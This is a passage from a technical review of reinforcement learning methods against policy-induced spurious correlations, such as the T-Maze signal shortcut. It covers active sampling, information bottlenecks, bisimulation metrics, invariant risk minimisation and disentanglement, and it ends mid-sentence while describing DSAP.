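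CUPID needs test runs in which the shortcut fails. In an ordinary test of the T-Maze agent, every run succeeds, so the method would have no failures to trace and might favour demonstrations that support the shortcut. Someone first has to detect the problem by forcing the agent off its route. CUPID can also only select from existing demonstrations, so it would not have helped if every vertical pull had taken place against the other background.

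Active sampling tries to find the informative recordings without any test runs. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained several Q-networks on the same data and sampled more often the transitions on which their advantage estimates disagreed. They tried this on three tasks:

- In a traffic gridworld, a yellow tile lit up whenever the vehicle ahead had stopped, and following the tile instead of the traffic light was correct for 98% of the data. With uniform sampling, an agent needed four times as many updates as one trained without the tile. Sampling by disagreement removed most of this delay.
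- In a maze, 6,000 recordings had the goal in the top right corner and 200 had it in a random place. Active sampling matched uniform sampling's best score in half the training steps, but both ended at similar scores.
- In the racing game *Enduro*, with the previous action shown on the screen, active sampling's best score was about 40% higher. Gupta and colleagues chose this game because only a few of the 20 Atari games they tried showed clear confusion of this kind.

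About 3% of the maze recordings were counterexamples, and training with uniform sampling eventually benefited from them too, which agrees with the CoinRun result. In *Enduro*, active sampling with 70% of the data beat uniform sampling with all of it, so collecting more data in the same proportions is unlikely to be the best remedy. Like exploration bonuses that rely on disagreement, active sampling could miss a shortcut that all the networks share.

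### Varied states and goals without new demonstrations

Another way to vary the data is to train a second network on states that the first one rarely visits. In policy distillation, a new "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained "teacher". Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, studied which states to use. Under strong assumptions, including a teacher that is optimal in the training contexts, they prove that the student's shortfall in new contexts is at most proportional to

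$$\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of student networks whose outputs are averaged, $\kappa$ measures how poorly the training data cover the variations in the test, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $N$.

They tested this with a simulated arm whose shoulder could be anywhere on a circle around the target. Students that trained with two, four and eight shoulder positions had average test returns of 0.39, 0.78 and 1.11, compared with about 1.17 in training. A harder version used four fixed combinations of shoulder position and arm pose. Adding recordings of the teacher from random poses, but no new shoulder positions, raised the test return from 0.39 to 0.49.

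In Four Rooms, the teacher was a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go. Ten students trained on its behaviour from varied starting states did significantly better in new layouts than the teacher, with about 12% more environment steps. A dataset that took half its data from a policy trained only to explore also worked well for distillation, but not for behavioural cloning. In distillation, the student learns what the teacher would do in the explorer's states, whereas behavioural cloning copies what the explorer did.

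However, distillation can pass on the teacher's mistakes. A T-Maze teacher that no longer uses the signal would choose the wrong goal from the upper path after purple, and students trained on that state would learn to do the same. The Four Rooms teacher had already trained from varied starts. All the tests used new contexts, so they don't show whether distillation helps an agent recover when it is moved off its route in a familiar context.

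Recordings also link each state to the goals that its demonstrator later reached. A common training method takes a state from a recording and treats a later state in the same recording as the goal. If all the recordings are short, the policy never learns to reach a distant goal, even when several recordings together cover the whole route.

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) breaks this link by drawing goals from a mixture of all the policies that collected the data. The method trains a generative model to predict where an agent could end up if it switched from one demonstrator's behaviour to another's whenever their paths met. Half of the training goals come from this model and half from the original recordings.

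| Tasks | Success without generated goals | Success with generated goals |
|---|---|---|
| Point mazes | 31% | 79% |
| Mazes seen through images | 29% | 56% |
| Object manipulation | 13% | 52% |

In the point mazes, each recording covered at most four cells, while the tests could span the whole maze. Lawson and colleagues also tried a model that generated goals only from within single recordings, and its average success rate was just 37%. The improvement therefore came mainly from combining recordings rather than from having more goals.

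This is closer to out-of-trajectory generalisation than most evidence from varied data, because the maze stays the same and only the pairing of state and goal is new. But the method needs recordings that pass through the same states. If a T-Maze demonstrator always goes up after green and down after purple, and the signal counts as part of the state, the two sets of recordings share no states, so no generated goal can pair green with down or purple with up.

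## Does limiting what the network retains remove the shortcut or entrench it?

The remedies so far change what the agent experiences. Representation regularisation instead adds a term to the training objective to restrict what the state representation can hold. Many shortcuts use details that the task doesn't need, such as a game's timer, so forcing the agent to discard detail might remove them. But the T-Maze agent fails because it has already discarded too much information.

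### Putting a price on information

The information bottleneck limits how much a representation $Z$ reveals about an input $X$. The measure is mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, which is how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. The result of a fair coin toss is one bit. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) gives the standard objective, which is to minimise

$$\beta\, I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y),$$

where $Y$ is the quantity to predict and $\beta$ sets the strength of the compression. In reinforcement learning, reward can take the place of prediction, so the agent maximises its return minus a price $\lambda$ for each bit about the state $S$ that it retains:

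$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda\, I(S;Z).$$

Mutual information is hard to compute for a neural network, so practical methods penalise an upper bound on it. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) uses an encoder that maps each state $s$ to a probability distribution $p(z \mid s)$ and draws the representation $z$ from it. The penalty is $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z \mid s)\,\|\,q(z))$, where $q$ is a fixed normal distribution. If the encoder outputs $q$ for every state, the penalty is zero and $z$ carries no information about the state.

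The random draw also makes the agent's actions noisier, which can end episodes early and destabilise training. Igl and colleagues therefore turned off the encoder's noise while the agent collected data and applied the noise in only part of each update. This helped their agents, but it also removes a source of varied behaviour that might break a policy-induced correlation.

Igl and colleagues argue for compression because an agent sees little variety early in training, when accidental correlations are common, and because compressed features tend to be more general. They concede that compression doesn't guarantee robustness when the data distribution shifts, but expect it to help in most tasks because the underlying mechanism, such as the laws of physics, stays the same. Policy confounding fits this argument poorly because the maze's rules never change, yet a representation that was sufficient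 on the agent's usual paths fails on others.

The experiments measured generalisation across environments:

- In Multiroom, a gridworld with a random layout of one to three rooms in each episode, the full method reached the goal in 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. The other fully trained agents solved under 3% and none.
- On CoinRun, agents trained on 500 levels and played new ones. Adding the full method to weight decay and data augmentation clearly improved their scores. Without those two techniques, scores on new levels fell as training went on, so the bottleneck alone did not prevent overfitting.

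*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) raised $\beta$ gradually during training. A pole-balancing policy trained this way still worked with physical parameters more than ten times larger than those in training. In a T-Maze, though, that schedule would compress most when the agent's behaviour was narrowest.

### Robust Predictable Control

An agent that can predict part of its next observation needs less information from it. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, built this into the price. Their method, RPC, learns an encoder $\phi$ and a model $m$ that predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. The agent trains on the reward

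$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \lambda\big(\log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\big).$$

The agent is penalised only for the information in each new representation that the model did not predict. The designer sets a limit on this information in bits, and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ to meet it.

At 0.3 bits per observation on a simulated walking task, RPC earned a return of 3,562. A bottleneck with a recurrent network earned 1,978, and versions that compressed each observation separately earned about 530. Compression also changed behaviour in a driving simulator, where compressed policies overtook less often and stayed further from the car ahead, because driving close to other cars requires more information.

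In robustness tests by Eysenbach and colleagues, RPC did better than the alternatives when many observations were missing, and compressed policies coped better with a heavier or more slippery simulated robot. The researchers also ran a test that comes close to a forced deviation. They took 20 states from each policy's own behaviour on the four-legged Ant and searched for small changes to those states that would hurt the policy most. Agents using three or more bits flipped over, while those using fewer stayed upright.

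That is useful evidence of stability near familiar states. However, the changes were small, and the search did not require the new states to be reachable. The researchers also did not check whether compression had removed a variable the agent would need further from its usual route.

Another of their results shows how compression could encourage a shortcut. They proved that if a policy uses $C$ bits per episode, then acting without looking at new observations reduces its expected return by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. This limits the loss if a sensor fails. But in a deterministic maze with a fixed start, a memorised sequence of actions earns the full return and uses no observations, so a penalty on information gives the agent no reason to prefer a policy that checks where it is.

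### Irrelevant variables and missing ones

Compression works best against details unrelated to anything the agent needs, such as a random background. They cost bits and earn no reward.

A timer is harder to remove. On a fixed route in "Watch the Time", the time and the location carry the same number of bits, so compression doesn't favour keeping one over the other. Once occasional delays break that link, storing the time as well as the location takes extra bits without increasing reward, so compression favours dropping the time. The bottleneck may therefore need varied behaviour to remove even an irrelevant variable.

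With the T-Maze signal, compression tends to entrench the shortcut. A bottleneck removes redundant information, and the signal is nearly redundant on the agent's usual paths, even though the agent needs it elsewhere.

### How cheap must the signal be?

The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose the two signals are equally common and the agent ends up on the other signal's path with probability $d$. The agent already retains its location, but relying on that alone lowers its average reward by $2d$, as with the slippery floors. Remembering the signal is therefore worth $2d$, ignoring any extra steps needed to cross over.

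The location already reveals most of the signal. The extra information is only whether the signal matches the path, which costs

$$h(d) = -d\log_2 d - (1-d)\log_2(1-d)$$

bits, where $h$ is the binary entropy. An all-or-nothing encoder, which keeps either the whole signal or none of it, does better without the signal once

$$\lambda > \frac{2d}{h(d)}.$$

| Chance of being on the other path, $d$ | Reward saved, $2d$ | Extra bits, $h(d)$ | Price above which the signal goes |
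|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.469 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.081 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.18 |

When the agent's behaviour is narrower, a smaller penalty is enough to remove the signal. The reward gained by keeping the signal falls in proportion to $d$, but the number of bits needed to keep it falls more slowly, because each occurrence of a rarer event carries more information. A mismatch that occurs once in a thousand episodes carries about ten bits. The penalty needed to remove the signal therefore falls slowly towards zero as $d$ approaches zero.

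A graded encoder can keep a noisy version of the signal, so it retains some of the signal at higher penalties. It drops the signal completely when the penalty per bit reaches $2/\log_2\!\big((1-d)/d\big)$, by the standard rate–distortion formula for a binary variable. This is 0.63, 0.30 and 0.20 for the last three rows, so the trend is the same. Real encoders may also do worse than the table suggests. An encoder that stores the signal separately, without exploiting its overlap with location, uses a full bit for it, which lowers the threshold to $2d$, or 0.002 in the last row.

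These penalty weights aren't directly comparable with those in published methods. The weights that worked best for Igl and colleagues were only $10^{-4}$ on CoinRun and $10^{-6}$ in Multiroom, but they multiply a different loss from the reward in this example.

RPC's reduced penalty for predictable information could make the signal easier to keep. If the current representation contains the signal, the model can predict that the next one will too, so carrying it forward ideally adds no penalty. But RPC also rewards the agent for staying where events are predictable, which could reduce $d$ and with it the benefit of remembering. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the most informative states for exploration may be the hardest to compress, and suggest seeking information while exploring and minimising it only when training the policy.

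The bottleneck's effect also depends on where it is applied. The same paper shows that maximum-entropy training is a special case of its objective, in which the bottleneck applies to the action itself. This version encourages varied actions, so it can raise $d$.

Once the representation has lost the signal, later layers can't recover it, because processing a representation can't add information about the original input. *Observations Meet Actions* states this rule as the data-processing inequality. Recovering the signal requires training the encoder on experience in which the signal matters.

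### Merging states that behave alike

Bisimulation determines what to discard by identifying interchangeable states. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. These are the conditions for a Markov representation, so merging bisimilar states is safe under any policy.

Exact equality is too strict when an agent estimates rewards and transitions from data. A bisimulation metric therefore measures how far apart two states are:

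$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big(|R(s,a)-R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\,P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big)\Big).$$

$W$ is the minimum average distance that probability must move between states to turn one distribution over next states into the other. In a deterministic environment, it is the distance between the two next states. Under this metric, states that earn the same reward now are still far apart if their futures differ.

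The standard algorithm is slow. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives its running time as proportional to $|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{S}|^4\log|\mathcal{S}|$, times a factor that depends on the accuracy required. Every extra binary variable doubles the number of states and so multiplies the work by more than 16. Suau and colleagues call Markov representations intractable in general, while *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that bisimulation groups can be computed in polynomial time. These claims are compatible because the time is polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables.

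Castro also considers the full metric too pessimistic, because it compares states under every action, including terrible ones that no sensible policy would take. Two states can have the same optimal value and still be far apart. Castro's alternative compares only what happens under the current policy $\pi$:

$$d^\pi(s,t) = |R^\pi_s - R^\pi_t| + \gamma\, W(P^\pi_s, P^\pi_t),$$

where $R^\pi_s$ and $P^\pi_s$ average the rewards and transitions over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s$. The distance limits how much the policy's own value can differ between two states. It gives no such limit for other policies.

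### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the policy-relative metric into a training method for agents that learn from images. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) samples pairs of observations from a replay buffer and trains the encoder to reduce

$$\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1 - |r_i-r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot \mid z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2,$$

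where $\hat P$ is a learned model of the next representation and $W_2$ is a variant of $W$ that is easy to compute for normal distributions. Distances between representations thus come to match differences in reward and in predicted future. SAC learns the policy from the same representation.

On simulated robot tasks with natural videos as backgrounds, DBC did substantially better than methods that reconstruct the image. An encoder trained with simple moving circles in the background also worked with video backgrounds. In a highway simulator, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC.

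The clouds and videos in these tests are irrelevant whatever the agent does, so success shows that DBC can remove distractions, but not that it keeps a needed variable when the policy makes that variable redundant.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this. They argue that their representation retains every variable that causally influences the reward, which would include the T-Maze signal. But their guarantee on values depends on the encoder's largest error over all pairs of states, whereas training reduces its error on pairs from the buffer. An upper-path state after a purple signal may not be in the buffer.

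### Merging under the current policy

A simplified T-Maze shows a further problem. Suppose the agent stands at a junction, one step from both goals, and its policy correctly goes up after green and down after purple. It earns +1 either way and the episode ends, so the policy-relative distance between "junction after green" and "junction after purple" is

$$d^\pi = |1-1| = 0.$$

The full metric compares the same action in both states. Going up earns +1 after green and −1 after purple, so the distance is 2. A representation that followed the policy-relative metric exactly would merge two states that require opposite actions, and the policy that justified merging them could no longer choose correctly in both. In DBC, the value function also trains the encoder and may keep the states separate, but only if the data include enough wrong choices.

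Suau and colleagues (2024) compare Castro's metric to a π-Markov representation and argue that grouping states by their similarity under one policy may harm out-of-trajectory generalisation. The pessimism that Castro wanted to avoid also protects an agent in states its policy would not normally reach.

The policy-relative metric can also entrench an irrelevant variable. If an agent already uses a timer to choose its actions, the same location at two different times leads to different actions and different rewards. The metric places those states far apart, so the encoder learns to keep the timer. Consistent with this, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) state in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that policy-relative bisimulation is certain to filter out irrelevant noise if the policy ignores that noise.

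Uninformative rewards may add to the difficulty. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) discusses tasks in which rewards are mostly zero or largely constant along a trajectory. A T-Maze agent that has settled on its two routes receives the same penalty at each step and the same +1 at the end of either route, so its rewards barely distinguish a green episode from a purple one.

### Can wider data repair the representation?

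The natural reply is that the data is at fault. If the agent visits every state and tries every action there, a π-Markov representation has to meet the same conditions as a Markov one, so the two no longer differ. The bottleneck example supports this, because if a coin toss decides which path the agent takes, $d$ is 0.5 and the signal is worth keeping at any penalty below 1.

A bisimulation method also has to compare the same action in both states. An agent that acts at random at the junction earns zero on average after either signal, so Castro's policy-relative distance between the two states is still zero, however much data the agent collects. The full metric separates them because it matches actions. Castro proved that a sampling algorithm converges to the full metric in deterministic environments, provided that every pair of transitions with the same action has some chance of being sampled.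 Wide coverage can therefore replace the computationally intensive sweep over all states, but covering everything is infeasible in large environments.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, combines the two approaches, using a bisimulation metric to measure the harm done by compression. The agent starts with a coarse representation and refines it once the remaining learning error is smaller than the error caused by the coarseness. The theoretical guarantee covers the worst state, but to keep the computation manageable, the method minimises an average over a chosen distribution, such as the replay buffer or the states the agent visits. With either choice, a state that the agent almost never reaches has almost no influence on what the representation keeps. Giving such states more weight would be safer. Rosas reports near-optimal performance under heavy compression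 in small problems with lookup tables, but the experiments don't test recovery from a deviation.

Restricting the demonstrator instead of the learner could make the data in imitation learning more varied. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) limits what the demonstrator knows about the task and derives a generalisation bound that depends on how much task information the demonstrator's internal representation contains. In a T-Maze, a demonstrator who learned the signal's colour only near the goals could not use it to choose a path, so the recordings would contain both signals on both paths, much as they would if the path were chosen by coin toss.

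In the largest recent test of bisimulation, Luo and colleagues compared five metric-learning methods with simpler baselines in 370 task configurations. The results give little reason to rely on the metric alone. Plain SAC was a strong baseline, and the commonly used greyscale video backgrounds added little difficulty. When they trained an encoder with only the metric loss, to isolate its effect, the benefit was marginal. Much of the success of one leading method came from normalising its features and training the representation to predict its own next value.

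All 370 configurations varied noise or distractions. None of these studies, from 2019 to 2026, forces a trained agent onto a substantially different route through a familiar environment, so the evidence that compression can remove a needed variable comes from theory and small examples. The Frozen T-Maze would be a suitable test. Researchers could train PPO there with several penalties per bit and several rates of random override, then flip the signal in the agent's input. This would show whether a smaller penalty is enough to make the agent stop encoding the signal as its behaviour narrows.

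## Can features be learned that stay reliable when behaviour changes?

Compression and bisimulation work on a single pool of experience, whereas invariance methods divide the experience into several environments and keep only the features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses the fact that a model based on causes should stay accurate when someone intervenes on its inputs or changes the setting, while a model based on accidental correlations can fail badly. Its method, invariant causal prediction, compares candidate models across several experimental settings and keeps those whose accuracy doesn't change, which with high probability include the causal model.

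This works when someone can supply a list of candidate variables, but an agent that sees a screen has only pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) therefore learns the features as well. Let $\phi$ be a network that turns an observation into features, $w$ a predictor that uses those features, and $R^e$ the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

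The sum favours accurate predictions. The constraint requires $w$ to be the best predictor in each environment separately, given the features. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) calls a predictor that satisfies this constraint invariant. If a feature predicts the outcome well in one environment and badly in another, the best $w$ differs between them, so no single $w$ satisfies the constraint. Solving this problem exactly is usually infeasible, so practical versions replace the constraint with a penalty.

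### Block MDPs

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) brought both ideas to reinforcement learning. A block MDP family is a set of environments that share hidden states, dynamics and rewards but differ in what the agent observes, as when a robot is filmed from different angles. Each observation must identify the hidden state uniquely.

An agent needs more than the direct causes of reward, because it has to predict the return. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the return also depends on their velocities. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for every causal ancestor of the reward. They prove that, under their assumptions, these variables form a Markov representation in every environment of the family. Their algorithm for linear problems works backwards:

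1. Invariant causal prediction finds the variables that predict the reward in the same way in all the training environments.
2. Each of these variables becomes a new target, and the method looks for the variables that predict its next value.
3. The search stops when it finds nothing new.

The running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, so for images the researchers trained neural networks instead. One encoder, $\phi$, extracts the features that all the environments share, and others extract what is specific to each. A classifier $C$ tries to identify the environment from the shared features, and $\phi$ trains to confuse it. The full loss is

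$$J = J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C\, H(C(\phi)),$$

where $J_D$ and $J_R$ are the errors in predicting the next observation and the reward, $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ are weights, and the entropy $H$ is highest when the classifier can only guess.

The experiments covered prediction, imitation and control:

- In a linear system with three variables and three training environments, the backward search discarded the irrelevant variable, and the resulting predictor made no error in new environments. An ordinary predictor gave that variable some weight, so its error grew without limit as the variable took more extreme values.
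- On images of a simulated running robot, the neural method trained with two background colours and then predicted better against new colours than a model trained on the pooled data. With only one training colour, it could not separate the robot from the background. Invariant risk minimisation learned slowly and was hard to tune.
- In imitation learning from two camera angles, errors from a new angle still rose during training, but more slowly than with the other methods.
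- In a CartPole task, SAC received extra inputs that copied the true state, multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in the test. The true inputs were noisy and the copies were not, which made the copies tempting. The new method greatly reduced the gap between training and test returns.

All four experiments change the environment or its observations, so they are evidence about new environments.

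### Treating policies as environments

Comparing data from different policies in the same environment can reveal a policy-induced correlation. Suau and colleagues suggest causal inference for future work but don't develop such a test. To see how it could work in the T-Maze, suppose that one policy always reaches the correct goal, while another chooses a goal independently of the signal. The table gives the mean reward on arrival, ignoring the time penalty, for different sets of inputs.

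| Known inputs | Optimal policy | Goal independent of signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 0 |
| Location | +1 | 0 |
| Signal | +1 | 0 |
| Location and signal | +1 (they always match) | +1 if they match, −1 if not |

Only the predictions in the last row hold under both policies. More generally, if a share $q$ of arrivals at the green goal follow a green signal, the mean reward there is $2q - 1$, which depends on the policy. If the signal is also known, the reward no longer depends on $q$.

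When a representation treats several states as one, their mean reward is a weighted average, and the policy sets the weights. If that average stays the same under every possible weighting, all the states must have the same reward. The same argument applies to the probabilities of the next representation. A representation that passes the test under every possible weighting therefore meets the formal definition of Markov.

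The policies have to differ in the behaviour that creates the spurious correlation. Ten PPO agents with different random seeds might all go up after green and down after purple, and then every row of the table would pass. Suppose instead that a second policy goes down after green and up after purple, then crosses over later. It also earns +1 at the green goal, so a test of rewards there would show no difference. But on the upper path, location implies a green signal under one policy and a purple signal under the other, so a test that uses location to predict the correct goal would fail there and expose the shortcut.

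A single training run may already contain suitable policies. If the replay buffer records when the agent collected each transition, early exploratory data and late data can serve as two environments. Separating them also gives rare experience more influence. If 99% of arrivals at the green goal come from the optimal policy and 1% from the independent one, a predictor that uses only location will predict 0.99, with a mean squared error of only 0.02 on the pooled data. That prediction is badly wrong on the exploratory data, where the mean reward is 0. Invariant risk minimisation evaluates the predictor on the exploratory data separately, however small its share of the total.

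However, the adversarial classifier from the block MDP method could do harm here. Suppose each policy in the table supplies half the data and the classifier is trained to predict which policy produced a sample. Location alone doesn't help, because both policies reach each goal half the time, and the signal alone doesn't help either. But only the independent policy produces mismatches between them, so a classifier given both can be right 75% of the time. The encoder can prevent this by dropping the signal, which produces the shortcut. The reward-prediction term counteracts this, so the result would depend on the weights $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$. A test across policies should compare how features relate to outcomes, while allowing how common the features are to change.

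Zhang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't directly apply either, because they assume that each environment results from an intervention on a single variable. A new policy changes the agent's actions and, through them, many variables at once.

### Why deleting the unreliable feature fails

The agent should still use location, even though location alone fails the test, because location becomes reliable once the agent combines it with the signal. The table shows that the signal alone fails too, since an agent that knows only the signal can't tell where it is.

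This limits CausalPPO, the version of PPO from *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* that masks the spurious features. In the paper's CartPole tests, those features indicated the best action during training but were noise in the test. On the standard task, ordinary PPO's return fell from 416 in training to 15 in the test, while CausalPPO scored 500 in both. With a heavier pole, ordinary PPO fell from 490 to 14, while CausalPPO scored 346 in training and 347 in the test. Masking removed the gap between training and test on both tasks, but it lowered training return on the heavier-pole task.

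A mask can hide the clock in "Watch the Time", but the T-Maze has nothing suitable to hide. Even a perfect choice of inputs would not be enough there, because the PPO agents that failed on the ice received the signal and learned to ignore it. An invariance test can identify the variables an agent needs, but training still has to make the network use them.

### Weaknesses known from supervised learning

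Researchers in supervised learning have questioned how well invariant risk minimisation works, notably in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). One difficulty is that a misleading combination of features can look invariant when there are few environments. Suppose two irrelevant features have covariances of 1 and 2 with the outcome in one environment, and 2 and 1 in another. Each feature's covariance changes between environments, but their sum has a covariance of 3 with the outcome in both.

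In general, for $d$ irrelevant features and $E$ environments, a weighted sum of the features has the same covariance in every environment if its weights satisfy $E - 1$ linear equations. When $d \geq E$, there are more unknowns than equations, so such a sum always exists. If the variances and covariances among the features also stay fixed, the best predictor based on this sum is the same in every environment. A screen has thousands of pixels, so a few policies may not be enough to rule out every false combination.

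The theory is also narrow. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main guarantee of the 2019 method holds only for linear features and linear predictors, and only if the training environments are diverse enough. That paper proposes a version for nonlinear problems. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025), which applies the approach to data without labels, cites other variants, including a Bayesian version, one that addresses the difficulty of optimisation, and one that adds an information bottleneck. The bottleneck may not suit the T-Maze, because compression can remove the signal.

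Better optimisation can't make up for a lack of variety in the data. If every policy in the data sends the agent up after green, the agent can't learn from those data whether the path or the signal determines the reward, whichever version of the objective is used.

### Image augmentation and salience

Data augmentation can also enforce invariance by training the network to give the same output for an image and an altered copy, such as one overlaid with another picture. This breaks the correlation between the outcome and any detail the alteration scrambles.

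In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) extend SAC by training the value function to predict the same return for original and altered images. Its prediction must also stay nearly the same when all but the most salient pixels, those with the largest effect on the value function's output, are blacked out. They also penalise the KL divergence between the action probabilities for the original and altered images, and use a separate model to train the encoder to predict rewards and next states.

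On five simulated control tasks with the hardest video backgrounds, the method averaged 853, compared with 747 for the best earlier method and 145 for plain SAC. Value consistency alone raised SAC's score to 733, and adding policy consistency raised it to 819. On robot manipulation with altered backgrounds and table textures, the method's average return in the hard setting was 65.1, compared with 46.7 for the next best method. In a driving simulator, agents trained with the method in clear weather at noon and tested in other weather drove 69% further without a collision than agents trained with the best alternative.

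Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for policy consistency, for the case where training and test differ only visually. They bound the loss of return by

$$\frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ the largest divergence between the policies in any state. The bound can't hold in general as written. As $\gamma$ approaches zero it approaches zero too, yet a policy that picks a worse action loses reward immediately. The experiments are better support for the method than this theorem.

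Augmentation, like random wall colours, leaves the T-Maze's link between path and signal intact. Recolouring the signal itself would change which goal is correct, so the network's output should change too. The salience requirement doesn't help either, because if the network already ignores the signal, blacking out the signal's pixels leaves the prediction unchanged and the loss at zero. The requirement can therefore stabilise whatever the network currently attends to, including a shortcut.

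### Hiding progress through the episode

Some shortcuts depend on how far an episode has progressed. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) trace one source of them to the common practice of sharing a network between the policy and the value function. They compare two levels of the Procgen game *Ninja* whose opening scenes require the same action, but which a PPO agent finishes in 24 and 50 steps. Because of discounting, the shorter level has a higher value at the start. A network can predict this difference by memorising each level's background, and a policy that shares the network may then depend on the background too.

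Their algorithm, IDAAC, uses separate networks. The policy network learns to predict advantages instead of values, because advantages depend less on how many steps remain. IDAAC also trains a discriminator $D$ to judge which of two observations from an episode came first. The policy's encoder $E$ minimises

$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D\big(E(s_i),E(s_j)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1-D\big(E(s_i),E(s_j)\big)\big),$$

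which is lowest when the discriminator gives each order a probability of one half.

IDAAC's average test score on Procgen, scaled relative to PPO, was 163.7, compared with 139.7 for the augmentation method UCB-DrAC. Without the adversarial term, which hides the order of observations, IDAAC scored 162.3. The standard deviations over ten runs were about 6 for both versions, so the term added little on average, and most of the improvement came from the separate networks and the advantage predictions.

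The adversarial term is nevertheless a natural remedy for reliance on timers. The clock in "Watch the Time" reveals the order of any two observations, so the encoder has to discard it to confuse the discriminator. On a fixed route, though, the agent's location reveals the order just as well, and the agent needs its location. Detours and delays make location a less reliable guide to the order but don't affect the clock's reliability, so this remedy also benefits from varied behaviour.

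Training an encoder to hide the order of observations would not remove the T-Maze shortcut. The agent's column shows how far it has gone, but its row stays the same along most of the route and shows only which path it is on. The encoder can therefore hide the order and still rely on the row instead of the signal. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that this kind of invariance won't help with every problem. They expect the largest gains in partly observed tasks that have goals and episodes that vary in length, such as navigation.

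### Separating correlated features

Disentanglement aims to give each property of the environment its own part of the representation, so that a change in one property changes only that part. Most methods enforce this by making the parts statistically independent, which fails when the properties are correlated in the data. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can create such correlations itself. For example, its position can become correlated with the goal's position as it learns the optimal policy.

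Their method, CMID, requires only conditional independence. For each feature $z_t^n$, it reduces

$$I\big(z_t^n;\, z_t^{-n} \mid z_{t-1}^n,\, a_{t-1}\big),$$

the information that the other features $z_t^{-n}$ add about this one once its previous value and the previous action are known. To estimate this, the algorithm finds samples with similar histories and swaps their other features. A discriminator tries to tell real samples from swapped ones, and the encoder trains to make them indistinguishable. In theory the condition should include the whole history, but one previous step worked better in practice because longer histories were harder to learn from.

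The T-Maze shows why the conditioning matters. Under the optimal policy, the row and the signal share one bit of information, so a penalty on all shared information could push the encoder to drop one of them. But in a deterministic maze, the previous row and action already determine the current row. The signal adds no information about it, so the conditional penalty is zero and the encoder can keep both. To use the previous action fully, the row feature would need to contain enough information about position to predict the result of moves near walls.

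However, CMID does not force the encoder to keep the signal, because a constant feature also satisfies the condition. Even if the encoder keeps both features, the policy can still use only one of them.

Dunion and colleagues tested colour correlations instead of policy-induced ones. Each task had two versions of the robot or object, with different dynamics. One was blue in 95% of episodes and the other was green in 95%. Adding CMID to SVEA, an augmentation method, raised returns by an average of 77% immediately after the researchers reversed or removed the correlation. On a pole-swinging task with 216 unseen colours, the average return was 692 with CMID and 220 without it. Training with CMID took 67% longer on average. The 5% of episodes that broke the correlation may matter a good deal to these results, and an agent that has settled on its route may produce no such episodes.

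### Deconfounded abstraction for reaching goals

A more recent method tries to learn which parts of the environment affect which others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DSAP*, study agents that receive a goal as an extra input. They argue that a hidden factor, such as an object's shape, can influence both the current state and the goal, and so create a false link between them. DSAP learns a causal graph $G$ that connects the current state variables and action to the next state variables. It gives the graph to both the network that simplifies the state and the policy. To adjust for the hidden factor, it averages over possible graphs:

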